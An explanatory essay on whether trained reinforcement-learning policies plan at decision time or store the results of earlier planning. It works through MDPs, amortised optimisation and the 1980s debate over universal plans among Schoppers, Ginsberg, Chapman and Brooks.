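# Do learned policies store the results of planning, and can planning be inferred from behaviour?

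## What do policy, planning and amortisation mean?

In artificial intelligence, a policy is a rule that gives an action, or a probability for each available action, in every situation an agent can meet. Policies can be learned through reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent improves its behaviour through reward, and today these learned policies are usually neural networks. An agent plans when, at the time of decision, it works out what would follow from several possible courses of action and compares the results. A chess program that examines millions of continuations before each move is planning. A network that computes a move from the position in one fixed run may not be planning, even when it picks the same move.

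Researchers disagree about whether such a network retrieves answers stored during training, applies rules of thumb, or works out consequences within its layers. The disagreement matters in practice because these different kinds of agents can behave alike for a long time and then diverge when circumstances change. It goes back to the 1980s, when AI researchers argued over "universal plans", functions that map every possible situation to an action that serves a fixed goal. To follow the dispute, readers need a few definitions from the theory of sequential decisions.

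### Markov decision processes

The standard formal setting is the Markov decision process, or MDP. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions available in each state, and a function p(s′, r | s, a), which gives the probability that an agent taking action a in state s will receive reward r and move to state s′. These probabilities depend only on the current state and action, so the state must include anything from the past that affects the future. In chess, for example, the state must include whether the king has moved as well as where the pieces are, because a king that has moved can no longer castle.

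A policy π assigns to each state s a probability π(a | s) for every action a. What makes a policy good is reward over the long run, so the theory attaches a value to each state, namely the total reward an agent can expect from that state onwards if it follows the policy. A discount factor γ, between 0 and 1, usually shrinks later rewards: a delay of k steps multiplies a reward by γᵏ. An optimal policy is one that no other policy beats in any state. The values under an optimal policy, written v∗, satisfy the Bellman optimality equation, which carries the name of the mathematician Richard Bellman:

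v∗(s) = maxₐ Σ p(s′, r | s, a) [ r + γ v∗(s′) ]

The left side is the value of the current state s. The bracket adds the immediate reward r to the discounted value of the next state s′. The sum covers every possible pair of next state and reward, weighting each pair's total by its probability, and maxₐ selects the action a with the largest expected total. Each state has one such equation, so a problem with n states gives n equations in n unknowns, which have a single solution for a finite MDP.

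The expected total for one action is its action value, q∗(s, a). When choosing an action, an agent that has only v∗ must look one step ahead to see where each action leads. With q∗, it only needs to pick the available action with the highest value, because q∗ already contains the result of each one-step look-ahead.

For example, suppose an agent starts in state S. Action L gives a reward of 3 and leads to A, where the agent can get no further reward. Action R gives a reward of 1 and leads to B, where the action "up" gives 6 and the only other action, "down", gives 0. Without discounting, v∗(A) is 0 and v∗(B) is 6, so q∗(S, L) = 3 + 0 = 3 and q∗(S, R) = 1 + 6 = 7. A planner at S derives these two totals, compares them and takes R, whereas an agent that considered only the next reward would take L.

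A stored policy for the same problem is a table with two entries that matter, R at S and up at B. It produces the same behaviour as the planner but contains neither the payments nor the totals. Nobody can work out the numbers behind an entry from the entry alone. With discounting, R is worth 1 + 6γ, which exceeds 3 whenever γ is above one third, so the same "R" fits both a patient agent and a fairly impatient one.

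### Models, search and the two times of planning

To arrive at 3 and 7, the planner needs a model, which is anything it can use to predict how the environment will respond to an action. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2020) defines a model as reversible access to the dynamics of the MDP. An agent that takes L in the real environment can't go back to the same moment and try R, but with a model it can try L, go back, and try R. The model need not be complete. *Planning and Learning with Tabular Methods*, a chapter from a draft of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on reinforcement learning, distinguishes models that list every outcome with its probability from models that produce one outcome at a time. For the sum of a dozen dice, the first kind would give the probability of every possible sum, and the second would simulate a roll and give its sum.

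Search is planning that generates and evaluates many candidate sequences of actions. The example has only three sequences (L; R then up; R then down), but the number grows exponentially with depth. With thirty actions available at each of ten steps, there are about 590 trillion. Practical planners therefore limit how far ahead they search. In receding horizon control, which *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes, the agent plans to a fixed depth, takes only the first action of the plan, observes its new state and plans again. The method can be slow because it runs a search or an optimisation at every step.

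Model-free reinforcement learning methods adjust a policy or a set of values directly from the rewards the agent receives, while model-based methods also use a model. *A Unifying Framework for Reinforcement Learning and Planning* (2020) also classifies algorithms by whether they store a global solution, such as a policy or value function covering all states, or work out only a local one for the current state. These criteria can conflict, as they do for AlphaZero, DeepMind's program for chess, shogi and Go, which has the rules of the game as a ready-made model, like a classical planner, but also learns a global solution. *Model-based Reinforcement Learning* counts AlphaZero as reinforcement learning because it stores that solution.

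These labels describe algorithms as their designers wrote them. A model-free algorithm has no model in its program, but the network it trains may still learn one.

The word "planning" does not specify when the planning happens. Sutton and Barto's draft applies it to any process that takes a model and produces or improves a policy, whenever that happens. *Brain-Inspired Planning for Better Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2025) separates decision-time planning, in which the agent uses its model to choose its behaviour as it interacts with the environment, from background planning, in which it uses the model to improve itself between interactions.

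Dyna-Q, an algorithm in the Sutton and Barto draft, is a simple form of background planning. After each real step, the agent updates a table of action values and records the outcome in a model. It then takes n imaginary steps. For each one, it randomly picks a state and action it has tried before, reads the predicted reward and next state from the model, and updates the table as if the event had just happened. To choose a real action, it looks up the one with the highest value, though it occasionally picks at random. In a maze of 47 states, an agent with no imaginary steps needed about 25 episodes to reach near-optimal paths. An agent with five imaginary steps per real step needed about five episodes, and one with fifty needed about three. Halfway through the second episode, the agent without planning had learned just the last move before the goal, while the agent with fifty imaginary steps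 already had a policy for much of the maze.

A finished Dyna-Q table therefore contains the results of planning, but reading an action from it involves no planning. When people ask whether a trained agent plans, they mean planning at decision time. Reinforcement learning researchers usually also require that the agent consult an explicit world model. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) drops that requirement. That is the right choice here, because the requirement would rule out every ordinary network before anyone had examined its internals.

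### Direct and amortised optimisation

Paying for computation once, in training, so that each later decision is cheap is called amortisation. Writers on AI alignment contrast it with direct optimisation, in which a system solves the problem in front of it when the problem arises. Amos (2022), in *Tutorial on amortized optimization*, sets out the mathematics for any task that requires repeated minimisation of a cost f(y; x), where x describes the situation and y is a candidate answer. Direct optimisation solves for this x:

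y∗(x) = arg min over y of f(y; x)

Here "arg min" means the y at which the cost is lowest. The next x requires the same labour again. Amortised optimisation instead fits one function ŷ, with adjustable parameters θ (the weights, if the function is a neural network), to a dataset of N situations and their solutions:

θ∗ = arg min over θ of (1/N) Σᵢ d( y∗(xᵢ), ŷ(xᵢ; θ) )

The term d measures the distance between the correct solution for the i-th situation and the function's output. After training, the system evaluates ŷ(x; θ∗) and no longer uses f. In the L/R problem, x is the state, y is the action, and f is the negative of the action value. At S, a direct optimiser compares −3 with −7 and chooses the action with the lower f. An amortised optimiser was trained on the pair (S, R), and its fitted function returns R.

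Training does not strictly need solved examples. Amos describes a second way to fit the function, which minimises the average cost of its own outputs:

θ∗ = arg min over θ of (1/N) Σᵢ f( ŷ(xᵢ; θ); xᵢ )

The version with solved examples includes distillation, which trains a network to reproduce the output of a slower system. The version without them includes many trial-and-error methods. For the L/R problem, the first needs a planner or an expert to supply "R", whereas the second needs only a score for whatever action the network currently favours. Training on solved examples minimises the distance between the network's answer and the supplied one, which ignores how serious a given error is and works badly when a situation has several equally good solutions. Training directly on the score avoids both problems but can settle on an answer that is better than similar answers without being the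 best. Either version can produce a network that stores the same "R", but with the second, no planner need ever have computed it.

Amortisation can greatly reduce computation time. In one example from Amos's tutorial, a network that compresses images of handwritten digits took 0.4 milliseconds to solve a batch of 1,024 optimisation problems. Solving them from scratch to the same quality took about 8 seconds. The drawback is that amortisation relies on the network to generalise. When x is far from the situations in the dataset, ŷ(x; θ∗) is not guaranteed to be close to y∗(x), whereas a direct optimiser with a correct model and enough time can handle an unfamiliar x as well as a familiar one.

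The idea reached machine learning from the study of probabilistic inference, which means calculating how likely hypotheses are given some observations. Stuhlmüller, Taylor and Goodman (2013), in *Learning Stochastic Inverses*, presented algorithms that do computation in advance so that they can quickly answer a wide range of later queries about a probabilistic model. Gershman and Goodman (2014), in *Amortized Inference in Probabilistic Reasoning*, tested whether people do something similar. They showed 146 participants a hierarchy of military officers whom an enemy was trying to bribe. An officer defected with probability 0.7 if the superior had defected and 0.3 if the superior had stayed loyal, and participants judged who had defected from partial information. One question supplied an intermediate step for a harder one. Each participant's answer to the simpler question helped to predict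 their answer to the harder one when the simpler question came first (a correlation of 0.28), but there was no significant relation when it came second. In a second experiment, people also answered the harder question relatively faster if the simpler one had come first.

A correlation of 0.28 is modest, and the experiments do not show which algorithm people used for any single question. Still, the effect of question order on both the content and speed of answers is hard to explain if people compute each answer afresh. On Gershman and Goodman's account, participants stored a partial result and combined it with new computation, so even this early form of amortisation involved more than looking up stored answers.

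### Storing plans and making them

People often confuse two questions: whether training stored the results of planning, and whether the trained network plans when it runs. The answer to one does not determine the answer to the other. A Dyna-Q table, for example, stores the results of planning but does not plan. Model-free training may involve no planner, but we still have to test whether the resulting policy plans.

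Both answers can also be yes. Suppose the four payments of the L/R problem vary from case to case and a network receives them as input. L pays a; R pays b and then offers a choice between c and d. A planner solves thousands of these cases and the network learns to copy its answers, which is standard amortisation. The correct answer is R exactly when b + max(c, d) is greater than a. A network of limited size may match the planner across all these cases most efficiently by working out the best action at B, adding its payment to b, and comparing the total with a. Training would then have stored a small planning procedure along with, or in place of, the results of planning.

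A feed-forward network computes from input to output without loops. One possible argument that such networks are unsuited to direct optimisation is that each run, called a forward pass, performs a fixed number of operations and cannot open new branches as tree search does. Other alignment researchers object that this argument treats one familiar design for search as the only one. Nobody knows the minimum requirements for a direct optimiser, and the space of feed-forward networks is large and rich enough that some of them might be direct optimisers.

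Amos's tutorial partly supports the objection. It describes semi-amortised models, which start from a learned first guess and improve it by K steps of gradient descent on the cost f. Because K is fixed, an engineer can write out the whole procedure as a single chain of operations, so a fixed computation can still optimise. It is harder to say whether training would discover such a procedure on its own. Mittal, Mahajan and colleagues (2025), in *Iterative Amortized Inference*, cite work in which networks that learn from examples in their input reproduce algorithms such as gradient descent under certain assumptions, but they consider it unclear how far those findings extend. The number of layers also limits how many successive steps fit into one pass, although a language model can partly get around this because each pass takes in the text that earlier passes produced.

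The objection seems right, but limited. "Amortised" describes how a network came to be, and we can't infer from that what the network does when it runs. But the fact that a network could contain a planner is no reason to think that a particular network does.

### Three hypotheses about a trained network

Evidence about particular networks bears on three hypotheses, and the L/R problem with varying payments shows how they differ. According to the stored-answers hypothesis, the policy retrieves actions it memorised for particular situations. It should then perform almost perfectly on payments in its training data and poorly on new combinations, except where the memorised answer for a similar case happens to be correct too.

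According to the learned-heuristics hypothesis, the policy follows general rules that don't represent future actions. One such rule would be to head for the side with the largest single payment. This rule picks R in the original problem, where the 6 lies behind R, and it also works in many cases the network has never seen. But it fails predictably in others. If L pays 6 while R pays 4 and then 5, the rule picks L, even though R pays 9 in total. Systematic errors in cases where a plausible rule gives the wrong answer are characteristic of a heuristic.

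Under the internal planning hypothesis, the network represents possible future actions or outcomes and uses them to choose the present action. It should get the 4-and-5 case right. While the agent is still at S, the network's activity should also carry information about what the agent would do at B, and an experimenter should be able to change the choice at S by altering that activity. The other two hypotheses give no reason to expect this. Internal planning does not require full search, so a network that follows a single line of play a few moves ahead would qualify.

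Good long-range behaviour does not distinguish among the three. A tic-tac-toe player trained by trial and error can learn to set multi-move traps for a short-sighted opponent without a model of that opponent or an explicit search through sequences of moves. Changing the rewards looks like a more promising test. If the 6 at B drops to 1, R is worth only 2 and a planner should switch to L, while a stored "R" stays as it was. But the planner can switch only if it receives information about the change. In another maze in the Sutton and Barto draft, a shorter path opened after 3,000 steps, and two of the three Dyna agents never used it. Their models did not contain the path, and further planning with those models only made the agents less likely to discover it. So an agent that fails to adapt may still be planning, but from an outdated model.

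Real systems may well mix all three. Training adjusts a network according to its outputs and doesn't specifically reward using a single method, so a chess network could hold memorised replies for common openings, rules of thumb for quiet positions and some look-ahead for forced sequences. People seem to mix methods too, acting largely from habit in familiar tasks or under mental load, and planning when a task is new and they have attention to spare. Finding look-ahead or memorisation in one class of positions is therefore weak evidence about how the network chooses moves in others.

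## Is the solution of a Markov decision process a plan?

In everyday speech and in classical AI planning, a plan is a list of steps. *Learning Generalized Policies for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning Domains* (2024) defines a classical problem as having one initial state, a set of goal states, and actions that each have exactly one result in a given state. A plan is a sequence of actions that leads from the initial state to a goal. The solution of an MDP is a policy, which gives an action for every state without committing the agent to a particular order of events. Some researchers ignore the distinction. Boutilier, Dean and Hanks (2011), in *Decision-Theoretic Planning*, use both "plan" and "policy" to mean a course of action. But the L/R problem shows that a policy contains more than a sequence of actions does.

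### Solving the example backwards

Backward induction solves a problem with a fixed number of steps by starting at the end. In the L/R problem, it first computes V(A) = 0 and V(B) = 6, and records "up" at B. It then moves back to S, treats these values as rewards received on arrival, and records R because Q(S, R) = 7 exceeds Q(S, L) = 3.

The solver never lists whole sequences, so it needs much less computation in larger problems. The ten-step problem with thirty actions per step has hundreds of trillions of possible sequences, but if the world has only 100 states, the solver computes at most 100 × 30 × 10 = 30,000 action values.

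The solution also covers A, a state the optimal agent never visits. The solver had to work out A's value before it could reject L. If A offered a choice between 2 and 0, then V(A) would be 2 and L would be worth 5. R would still be better, but the policy would include an instruction for A, "take the 2", that an optimal agent starting at S never uses. In *What type of inference is planning?*, Lázaro-Gredilla, Ku and colleagues (2024) solve a standard MDP in two separate passes. A backward pass computes the values, and a forward pass computes the probability that the optimal agent is in each state. At the second step of the L/R problem, the forward pass gives B a probability of 1 and A a probability of 0.

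The classical plan, "R, then up", covers only the states the agent expects to visit. If something pushes the agent into A, the policy has an action for that state but the plan does not. A robot that follows a plan blindly may not notice that it is in the wrong place. Kaelbling (1987), in *An Architecture For Intelligent Reactive Systems*, considered following a plan this way acceptable only for simple tasks in carefully engineered surroundings.

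### Schoppers's universal plans

When Schoppers (1987) wrote *Universal Plans for Reactive Robots in Unpredictable Environments*, engineers programmed reactive robots by hand. He proposed that a planner could produce the reactions automatically. His problems specified a goal condition but no starting state, so the planner couldn't commit to one course of events and instead prepared a reaction for each situation it anticipated, including sabotage. The universal plan also identified the facts that the robot must monitor at each moment.

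Schoppers claimed that one universal plan compactly represents every classical plan. In a deterministic world, following the universal plan's reactions from any starting state and writing down the actions gives a classical plan. In the L/R problem, this gives "R, up" from S and "up" from B. But if the universal plan holds only one action per state, it gives only one classical plan per starting state and leaves out other routes to the goal.

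One of Schoppers's examples involved a robot and a baby. *OBDD-based Universal Planning for Synchronized Agents in Non-Deterministic Domains* (Jensen and Veloso, 2011) describes a small version in which the robot must lift a block from position 0 to position 3, one position per action, while the baby hits the robot at every step. Each hit may break the robot permanently. A sensible universal plan is to lift whenever the robot is working and the block is below position 3.

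Schoppers's own system was more than a table matching situations to actions. Schoppers (1989) writes in *Representation and automatic synthesis of reaction plans* that the program executing a universal plan can usually find something to do before any planning, by searching through a description of what each action does. Its choice may be late or badly wrong, so the planner adds rules to improve it, which Schoppers likens to advice. Later theorists mostly kept only the mathematical core, a function from situations to actions. *Universal Plans* (2024) uses "universal plan" differently, to mean a single fixed sequence of actions that succeeds in every problem of a given set.

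### Where universal plans and MDP policies coincide

Universal plans and MDP policies have the same form, except that a policy may assign probabilities to actions. Jensen and Veloso therefore regard reinforcement learning as universal planning with a reward function in place of the goal. Unlike a goal, which only divides outcomes into success and failure, a reward function can rank a total reward of 7 above a total of 3.

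The two traditions also describe uncertainty differently. The universal planners that Jensen and Veloso discuss are given the possible outcomes but not their probabilities. A strong plan reaches the goal whichever outcomes occur. A strong cyclic plan may revisit states, but it can always still reach the goal. *Iterative Depth-First Search for Fully Observable Non-Deterministic Planning* (2022) explains that such a plan will almost surely succeed under a fairness assumption, roughly that every possible outcome eventually occurs. Neither kind of plan exists for the robot with the baby, because the first blow might break the robot. Jensen and Veloso therefore offer an "optimistic" algorithm, which produces plausible plans that aren't guaranteed to reach the goal.

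An MDP adds the missing probabilities. The robot must survive two blows before its third lift, so if each blow breaks it one time in ten, it succeeds 0.9 × 0.9 = 81% of the time. A solver can use that figure to compare this method with a slower but safer one. However, the model is more complicated. Jensen and Veloso expect planners without probabilities to handle larger state spaces, and reinforcement learning to produce better policies.

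A universal plan also doesn't have to be optimal. On the loosest definition it doesn't even have to reach the goal, since any function from states to actions qualifies. Jonsson and Backstrom, in *On the Size of Reactive Plans*, tighten the definition and show how easily a reasonable design can fail. In everyday terms, their example is a robot that could open a door in one step, but whose planner always has it flip a lamp switch first. Each plan would work if the robot finished it. But a robot that replans after every action only ever carries out the first step, so it will switch the lamp on and off for ever.

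The differences disappear with suitable rewards. Suppose reaching the goal gives a reward of 1 and ends the task, all other rewards are 0, and there is no discounting. The value of a state is then the probability of reaching the goal from it. If every possible outcome has some fixed positive probability, a strong cyclic plan succeeds with probability 1 from its starting state, so no policy can do better from there. A discount factor below 1 also rules out the lamp-switching, because delay then reduces the reward, and in a deterministic world the optimal policy takes a shortest route from every state that can reach the goal. Boutilier and colleagues point out that most AI planning models are special cases of MDPs. For goal problems like these, the solution of an MDP is therefore a universal plan, and a classical plan is the path it follows from one starting state when nothing is uncertain.

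### Planning on being able to react

When outcomes are uncertain, choosing the best sequence and choosing the best policy are different problems:

best sequence: max over a₁, …, a_T of E[total reward]

best policy: max over π of E[total reward]

Here E means the expected value. The best policy never does worse than the best fixed sequence of actions, because a policy can ignore the state and follow that sequence. A policy can also do much better. Suppose that L gives a reward of 5, and that a coin toss decides whether the reward of 6 at B is behind "up" or "down". The agent sees the coin when it reaches B. "R, then up" gives 1 plus an average of 3, for a total of 4, and so does "R, then down". A planner that compares fixed sequences therefore takes L. But an agent that takes R can look at the coin at B and collect the 6 every time, so the expected reward for taking R is 7. Replanning at the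 next step doesn't help the planner, because it has already taken L.

Lázaro-Gredilla and colleagues built a test of this kind. An agent has six moves and is rewarded for finishing at the goal, which is one of six locations. When a control knob is at its highest setting, the agent can jump to any location, but the correct jump depends on where it is. Turning the knob or standing at the goal sends the agent to a random other location. Turning the knob down makes jumps more likely to land on the goal regardless of the move chosen, but cuts the final reward from 1 to 0.33. A planner that accounted for its ability to react later left the knob alone and waited until the last move to jump, earning a reward of 1. A planner that scored fixed sequences of moves spent five moves turning the knob to zero and received 0.33, even though it replanned at every step. A third method, which scored single trajectories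 of states and actions, would have averaged about 0.13.

That problem was designed to expose the fault, so the size of the gap means little. The paper's tests on 5,000 small random problems are more informative. Its approximate method of planning with reactions beat exact methods based on fixed sequences when outcomes were highly random, but lost to them when outcomes were nearly certain. If the start is known and the dynamics are deterministic, an agent needs only a sequence.

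### What the finished function leaves out

The stored policy for the original L/R problem includes neither the model nor the totals, so it doesn't preserve the reason for choosing R. If an agent also keeps its action values, 7 for R and 3 for L, we can infer that R would remain the better choice as long as the reward for L rose by less than 4. But we can't infer from the 7 that 1 comes now and 6 comes later at B.

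Suppose someone swaps the exits, so that L leads to B and R leads to A. L is now worth 3 + 6 = 9 and R is worth 1, but the stored entry is still R. The entry can also become wrong when only the goal changes. If the task becomes reaching A in the original layout, R is the wrong action. A planner that learns of either change can adapt, as it can to a changed payment, and revaluation tests use this difference between planners and stored policies. *In Defense of Reaction Plans as Caches* (Schoppers, 1989) describes universal plans as stored reactions that save time but take up more space. It was a reply to Matthew Ginsberg, who argued that the space required would be far too large. *Ginsberg Replies to Chapman and Schoppers* (Ginsberg, 1989) distinguishes pure reactive plans, which specify an action for every situation, from caching plans, which cover only some situations and mainly store the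 results of earlier planning.

One remedy is to make the goal part of the input. A goal-conditioned policy, π(a | s, g), gives an action for each combination of state s and goal g. At S it would return L for the goal "reach A" and R for the goal "reach B". The network in the earlier version of the problem was conditioned on rewards in the same way, since it received all four payments as input. Such policies can respond to changes in their input from one decision to the next, but they act as if anything left out, such as where the exits lead, is the same as it was in training.

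Jonsson and Backstrom consider an extreme case, a planner that receives the state, the goal and a description of the available actions, finds a shortest plan, and outputs only the first step. For any fixed goal, this planner is a function from states to actions, so it meets their definition of a universal plan. An enormous table of precomputed answers meets it too. The definition constrains which action the system outputs, but not how the system chooses it. A trained policy can therefore be called a universal plan whether or not it plans.

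An agent following a policy also needs to know which state it is in. Suppose that L still gives a reward of 5 in the coin example, but the agent can see the coin only at S. The two cases then look identical at B, and a policy that uses only the current observation gets an average of 4 from R. If the agent remembers what the coin showed, it can get 7. If it instead receives a hint at S that is right 80% of the time, it should believe at B, with probability 0.8, that the 6 is where the hint indicated. The expected reward from R is then 1 + 0.8 × 6 = 5.8, which is still more than L gives. Boutilier and colleagues represent this kind of uncertainty as a probability distribution over states, which a policy can take as input instead of the state. Simpler forms of memory can be enough. Chapman (1989), in *Penguins Can Make Cake*, explained that Pengi, a program he had designed with Philip Agre,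 kept some information in its visual system and so could act differently on identical sensor readings. Chapman gave this as one reason why Pengi was not a universal plan.

### Brooks's objection and the replies

The roboticist Brooks (1987) argued in *Planning Is Just a Way of Avoiding Figuring Out What to Do* that plans are useful to a designer or an observer but "provide nothing to a robot operationally". In his fable, neuroscientists receive a computer that runs programs in FORTRAN, an early programming language. They know that running a program involves compiling, linking and loading, so they probe the circuits for the place where each happens. The circuits seem to produce mostly noise, and many of the neuroscientists come to believe that a rotating mechanical part does all the computing. Brooks argued that people who study a device they did not design can easily divide its workings into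 the wrong parts, and he thought "planning" and "executing the plan" might be such a division.

Brooks also asked at what level a robot's plan exists. A traditional planner might issue the step "move from A to B". On a real robot, another planner had to find a path around the furniture, and sometimes a third worked out how to accelerate the motors. At some level, every system relied on a program that produced the right action without planning. Brooks saw no reason why such programs could not also replace the planners above them. In one of his examples, a robot arm presses a tilted peg against a surface and lets it slide until its lowest corner drops into the hole, though no program predicts exactly where the arm will be.

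This is a good argument against assuming a plan wherever behaviour looks purposeful, but a weaker one for the claim that robots never use plans. In the peg example, as Brooks acknowledged, something still has to arrange the forces so that the peg ends up in the hole. The planning may just have happened earlier. And some robots of the period did form plans and act on them. *Reasoning and Planning In Dynamic Domains* (Georgeff, Lansky and Schoppers, 1987) described a mobile robot whose program explicitly represented its beliefs, desires and intentions and could reason about them. The robot could start acting with its plans only partly worked out. Its intentions were structures in the program that helped determine what it did, not just an observer's summary of its behaviour. Schoppers, who co-wrote the paper, had also invented universal plans.

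Even Chapman, who denied that activity generally requires plans, thought that many tasks require making and using them. In *What are plans for?*, Agre and Chapman (1988) questioned what using a plan involves. They contrasted plans as programs, which an agent executes, with plans as communication, which an agent interprets much as a person follows spoken directions. A plan used as communication can leave out most of what the agent will do, because the agent can work out the rest on the spot.

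Brooks proposed to settle the matter by building robots with and without planners and seeing which worked better. That comparison could show whether planners are useful, and the engineers would know which robots had planners because they had built them in. Nobody knows in advance whether a trained network contains a planner, and anyone who looks inside for one is in much the same position as the neuroscientists with their computer.

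## How large must a policy be to replace planning?

Every goal has a universal plan in principle, but a robot can only use one that fits in its memory. With n yes-or-no sensors there can be 2ⁿ situations, about a million for twenty sensors and about a trillion for forty, so a table with one entry per situation quickly becomes too big to build. A policy can be represented in other ways, and in 1989 AI researchers disagreed about how much smaller these could make it.

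### Ginsberg's counting argument

Ginsberg, in *Universal Planning* (1989), argued that most universal plans cannot be compressed much. He assumed that an agent stores its policy as a circuit of gates, each with two binary inputs and one binary output. He also assumed that the agent's n sensors can show any combination of readings, and that these readings determine the right action. He then compared the number of possible policies with the number of possible circuits.

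If an agent has n binary sensors and one action that it can either take or not take, a policy is a list of 2ⁿ yes-or-no answers, one for each situation. There are therefore 2^(2ⁿ) possible policies. With two sensors, there are four situations and sixteen policies.

A gate with two binary inputs has four input combinations, so there are 2⁴ = 16 types of gate. In a circuit of g gates, each of the 2g gate inputs can come from any of the n sensors or g gates, and so can the final yes-or-no signal. The number of circuits is therefore at most:

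16ᵍ (g + n)²ᵍ⁺¹

Each circuit computes one policy, so g gates can be enough for every policy only if there are at least as many circuits as policies. In logarithms to base 2, this means:

4g + (2g + 1) log₂(g + n) ≥ 2ⁿ

For n = 20, the right side is 1,048,576 and g must be about 31,000. For n = 40, the right side is about 1.1 trillion and g must be about 15 billion. Going from 20 to 40 sensors multiplies the number of gates needed by nearly half a million.

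These figures are for the hardest policies, but nearly all policies are almost as hard. For 20 sensors, circuits with 15,000 gates, about half the required number, can compute fewer than one in 2^572,000 policies. Ginsberg pointed out that accepting slightly inaccurate actions, such as a movement of 1.5 inches instead of 1.6, doesn't remove the need for exponentially many gates, because even a single yes-or-no decision requires them.

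The count applies to policies in general, so it doesn't give the size of any particular useful one. Ginsberg acknowledged this. If a sensor reported "You should take action 1 now", for instance, the circuit would need almost no gates. He also saw that a computer running a planning program is itself a collection of gates, so the same count might seem to make planning impossible. He answered that people solve planning problems by working out what to do, and that a program could imitate them if the world behaves predictably. He admitted that this reasoning was delicate, since a predictable world might also allow compact policies.

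Ginsberg therefore needed examples to show that useful policies are as unwieldy as arbitrary ones. One was stacking nine lettered blocks to spell "fruitcake". Nine blocks have more than 9! = 362,880 arrangements. Nils Nilsson, another AI researcher, had produced a universal plan for the task, but only by inventing sensors that reported how much of the word was complete and which block to move next. In chess, moving one piece by a single square can change the best move, so a policy can't safely treat similar positions alike. Ginsberg also returned to Schoppers's baby, who this time keeps moving the blocks. A person might respond by carrying both blocks at once or locking the baby in the bathroom, perhaps depending on whose baby it is.

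His conclusion was narrower than the title of his article suggests. He thought it impractical to prepare for every situation and never plan again, but he had no objection to preparing for all reasonably likely contingencies. He also accepted approximate universal plans for tasks like locomotion or playing a video game, where speed matters most.

### Chapman's reply and the Blockhead program

Chapman replied that the count applies to any function with many inputs, not just to choosing actions. It would therefore also show that vision is impossible, because an arbitrary function of an image needs a circuit whose size is exponential in the number of pixels. Vision is possible because images have structure. Many combinations of pixels never occur, and a system can sort the rest into categories with little computation. Chapman expected the relation between perception and action to have similar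 structure, and he noted that Ginsberg had relied on the same regularity to defend planning.

He supported the reply with a program called Blockhead, which solves a more general version of the fruitcake problem by copying any stack of lettered blocks. Blockhead has a visual system and a central circuit. The visual system keeps a few markers, which point to places in the scene. The circuit can make the visual system move a marker one block up or down, jump a marker to the next object, put one marker where another is, or find a block with a given letter.

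To copy a stack, Blockhead first puts a marker on any block, moves the marker down to the table and then jumps it to the right until it reaches the bottom of the rightmost stack, which is the one to copy. Blockhead reads the letter there and finds another block with the same letter. If other blocks are on top of the matching block, Blockhead moves another marker to the top of the pile and moves those blocks to the table one at a time. It then puts the matching block on the new stack, moves the first marker up by one block and repeats. When the first marker reaches empty space, the copy is complete.

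Chapman showed Blockhead solving a problem with 45 blocks, which have 45!, or about 10⁵⁶, configurations. Blockhead acts correctly in all of them with a central circuit of 152 gates. The circuit can be so small because most of each configuration is irrelevant to the next step. To uncover a block, for example, Blockhead doesn't need to identify the blocks on top of it.

The figure of 152 gates leaves out the visual system, which does much of the computation. Chapman admitted that this system was unrealistic, since it read the blocks' positions directly from the simulation's data instead of from an image. Some of the saving in circuit size also comes from memory and extra time. The markers record Blockhead's progress, so its next step depends on more than the current scene, and it makes many small marker movements for each block it moves.

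Even so, Blockhead is a good answer to the fruitcake example. Apart from reading letters, its visual operations are general-purpose, and Chapman cited evidence that human vision includes them, so Ginsberg could object less easily than with Nilsson's sensors that they had been designed for the problem. The program shows that a vast number of situations does not by itself require a vast policy. It is little evidence about chess or the baby, since Chapman called Blockhead a trivial system for a trivial problem. It also doesn't try to use as few moves as possible. If several blocks have the right letter, it takes whichever one its visual system finds, even if that block is at the bottom of a pile.

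### Schoppers's reply and the size of real plans

In his reply, Schoppers accused Ginsberg of arguing from one extreme, where an agent computes everything when it makes a decision, against the other, where it stores everything. Schoppers considered both undesirable but was willing to use more space than Ginsberg was. He also pointed out that universal plans store reactions for classes of situations, so they don't need a separate entry for each situation.

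Schoppers later put numbers on this in *Estimating Reaction Plan Size* (1994). He objected that Ginsberg's estimate treats the sensors as independent, which they aren't in a real domain. For example, a block on the table can't also be on another block. Schoppers therefore based his estimate on w, the number of combinations of sensor readings that can occur, and found that the average plan should grow in proportion to w / log w. This correction alone doesn't make universal plans practical, because w can still be enormous. With N blocks, it is about Nᴺ.

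Schoppers's actual plans for the blocks world grew only in proportion to N³. For nine blocks, Nᴺ is about 387 million and N³ is 729. For 45 blocks, Nᴺ has 75 digits and N³ is 91,125. Constant factors also affect the true sizes, but none could make up for this difference in growth.

He attributed the saving to variables that the agent fills in as it acts. A rule such as "if something is on block x, remove it" works for every block, so the plan doesn't need a separate rule for each one. Blockhead's markers work similarly, since the circuit can use the same instruction about "the marked block" whichever block is marked.

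Schoppers also derived a general estimate. If each action has p preconditions, v of them introduce a new variable, and each variable has b possible values, the expected size of the plan grows in proportion to:

(w / log w)^(1 / log_p(p + (b − 1)v))

Without variables, v is 0 and the exponent is 1, so the plan stays the same size. With three preconditions, one new variable and nine possible values, the exponent is about 0.46, which would reduce a plan of 100 million entries to fewer than 5,000. The reduction therefore depends on how far the same rules apply to different objects. Blocks are an ideal case because they differ only in their labels.

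Ginsberg opened his rejoinder by agreeing that pure reactive plans are distinct from caches. His article had already allowed for caches of likely situations. On that reading, he and Chapman still disagreed about what an agent should do when its cache has no entry. Ginsberg thought it would have to plan, but Chapman thought the classical planners of the time needed too much computation, and reactive systems looked too little ahead, for a combination of the two to be useful.

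### The trade-off between size and speed

Jonsson and Backstrom thought neither side had settled the matter rigorously. Complexity theory offered a way to do so. A quantity is polynomial if it grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size, n, such as n³. Exponential quantities, such as 2ⁿ, eventually outgrow every polynomial. A universal plan counts as small if its size is polynomial, and as fast if it chooses each action in polynomial time.

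Jonsson and Backstrom describe an early result by Bart Selman, who showed in 1994 that, under a standard assumption, some blocks-world goal has no small, fast universal plan that always produces a shortest sequence of moves. Blockhead doesn't contradict this, because it doesn't look for shortest sequences. Finding some plan in the blocks world is easy, but Gupta and Nau proved in *On the complexity of blocks-world planning* (1992) that finding a shortest one is NP-hard. An NP-hard problem is at least as hard as any problem whose solutions a computer can check in polynomial time.

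Jonsson and Backstrom required less of a universal plan than Selman did. It only had to be complete, meaning that it eventually reaches the goal from every state where that is possible. They proved that for some families of problems, no universal plan is small, fast and complete unless the polynomial hierarchy collapses.

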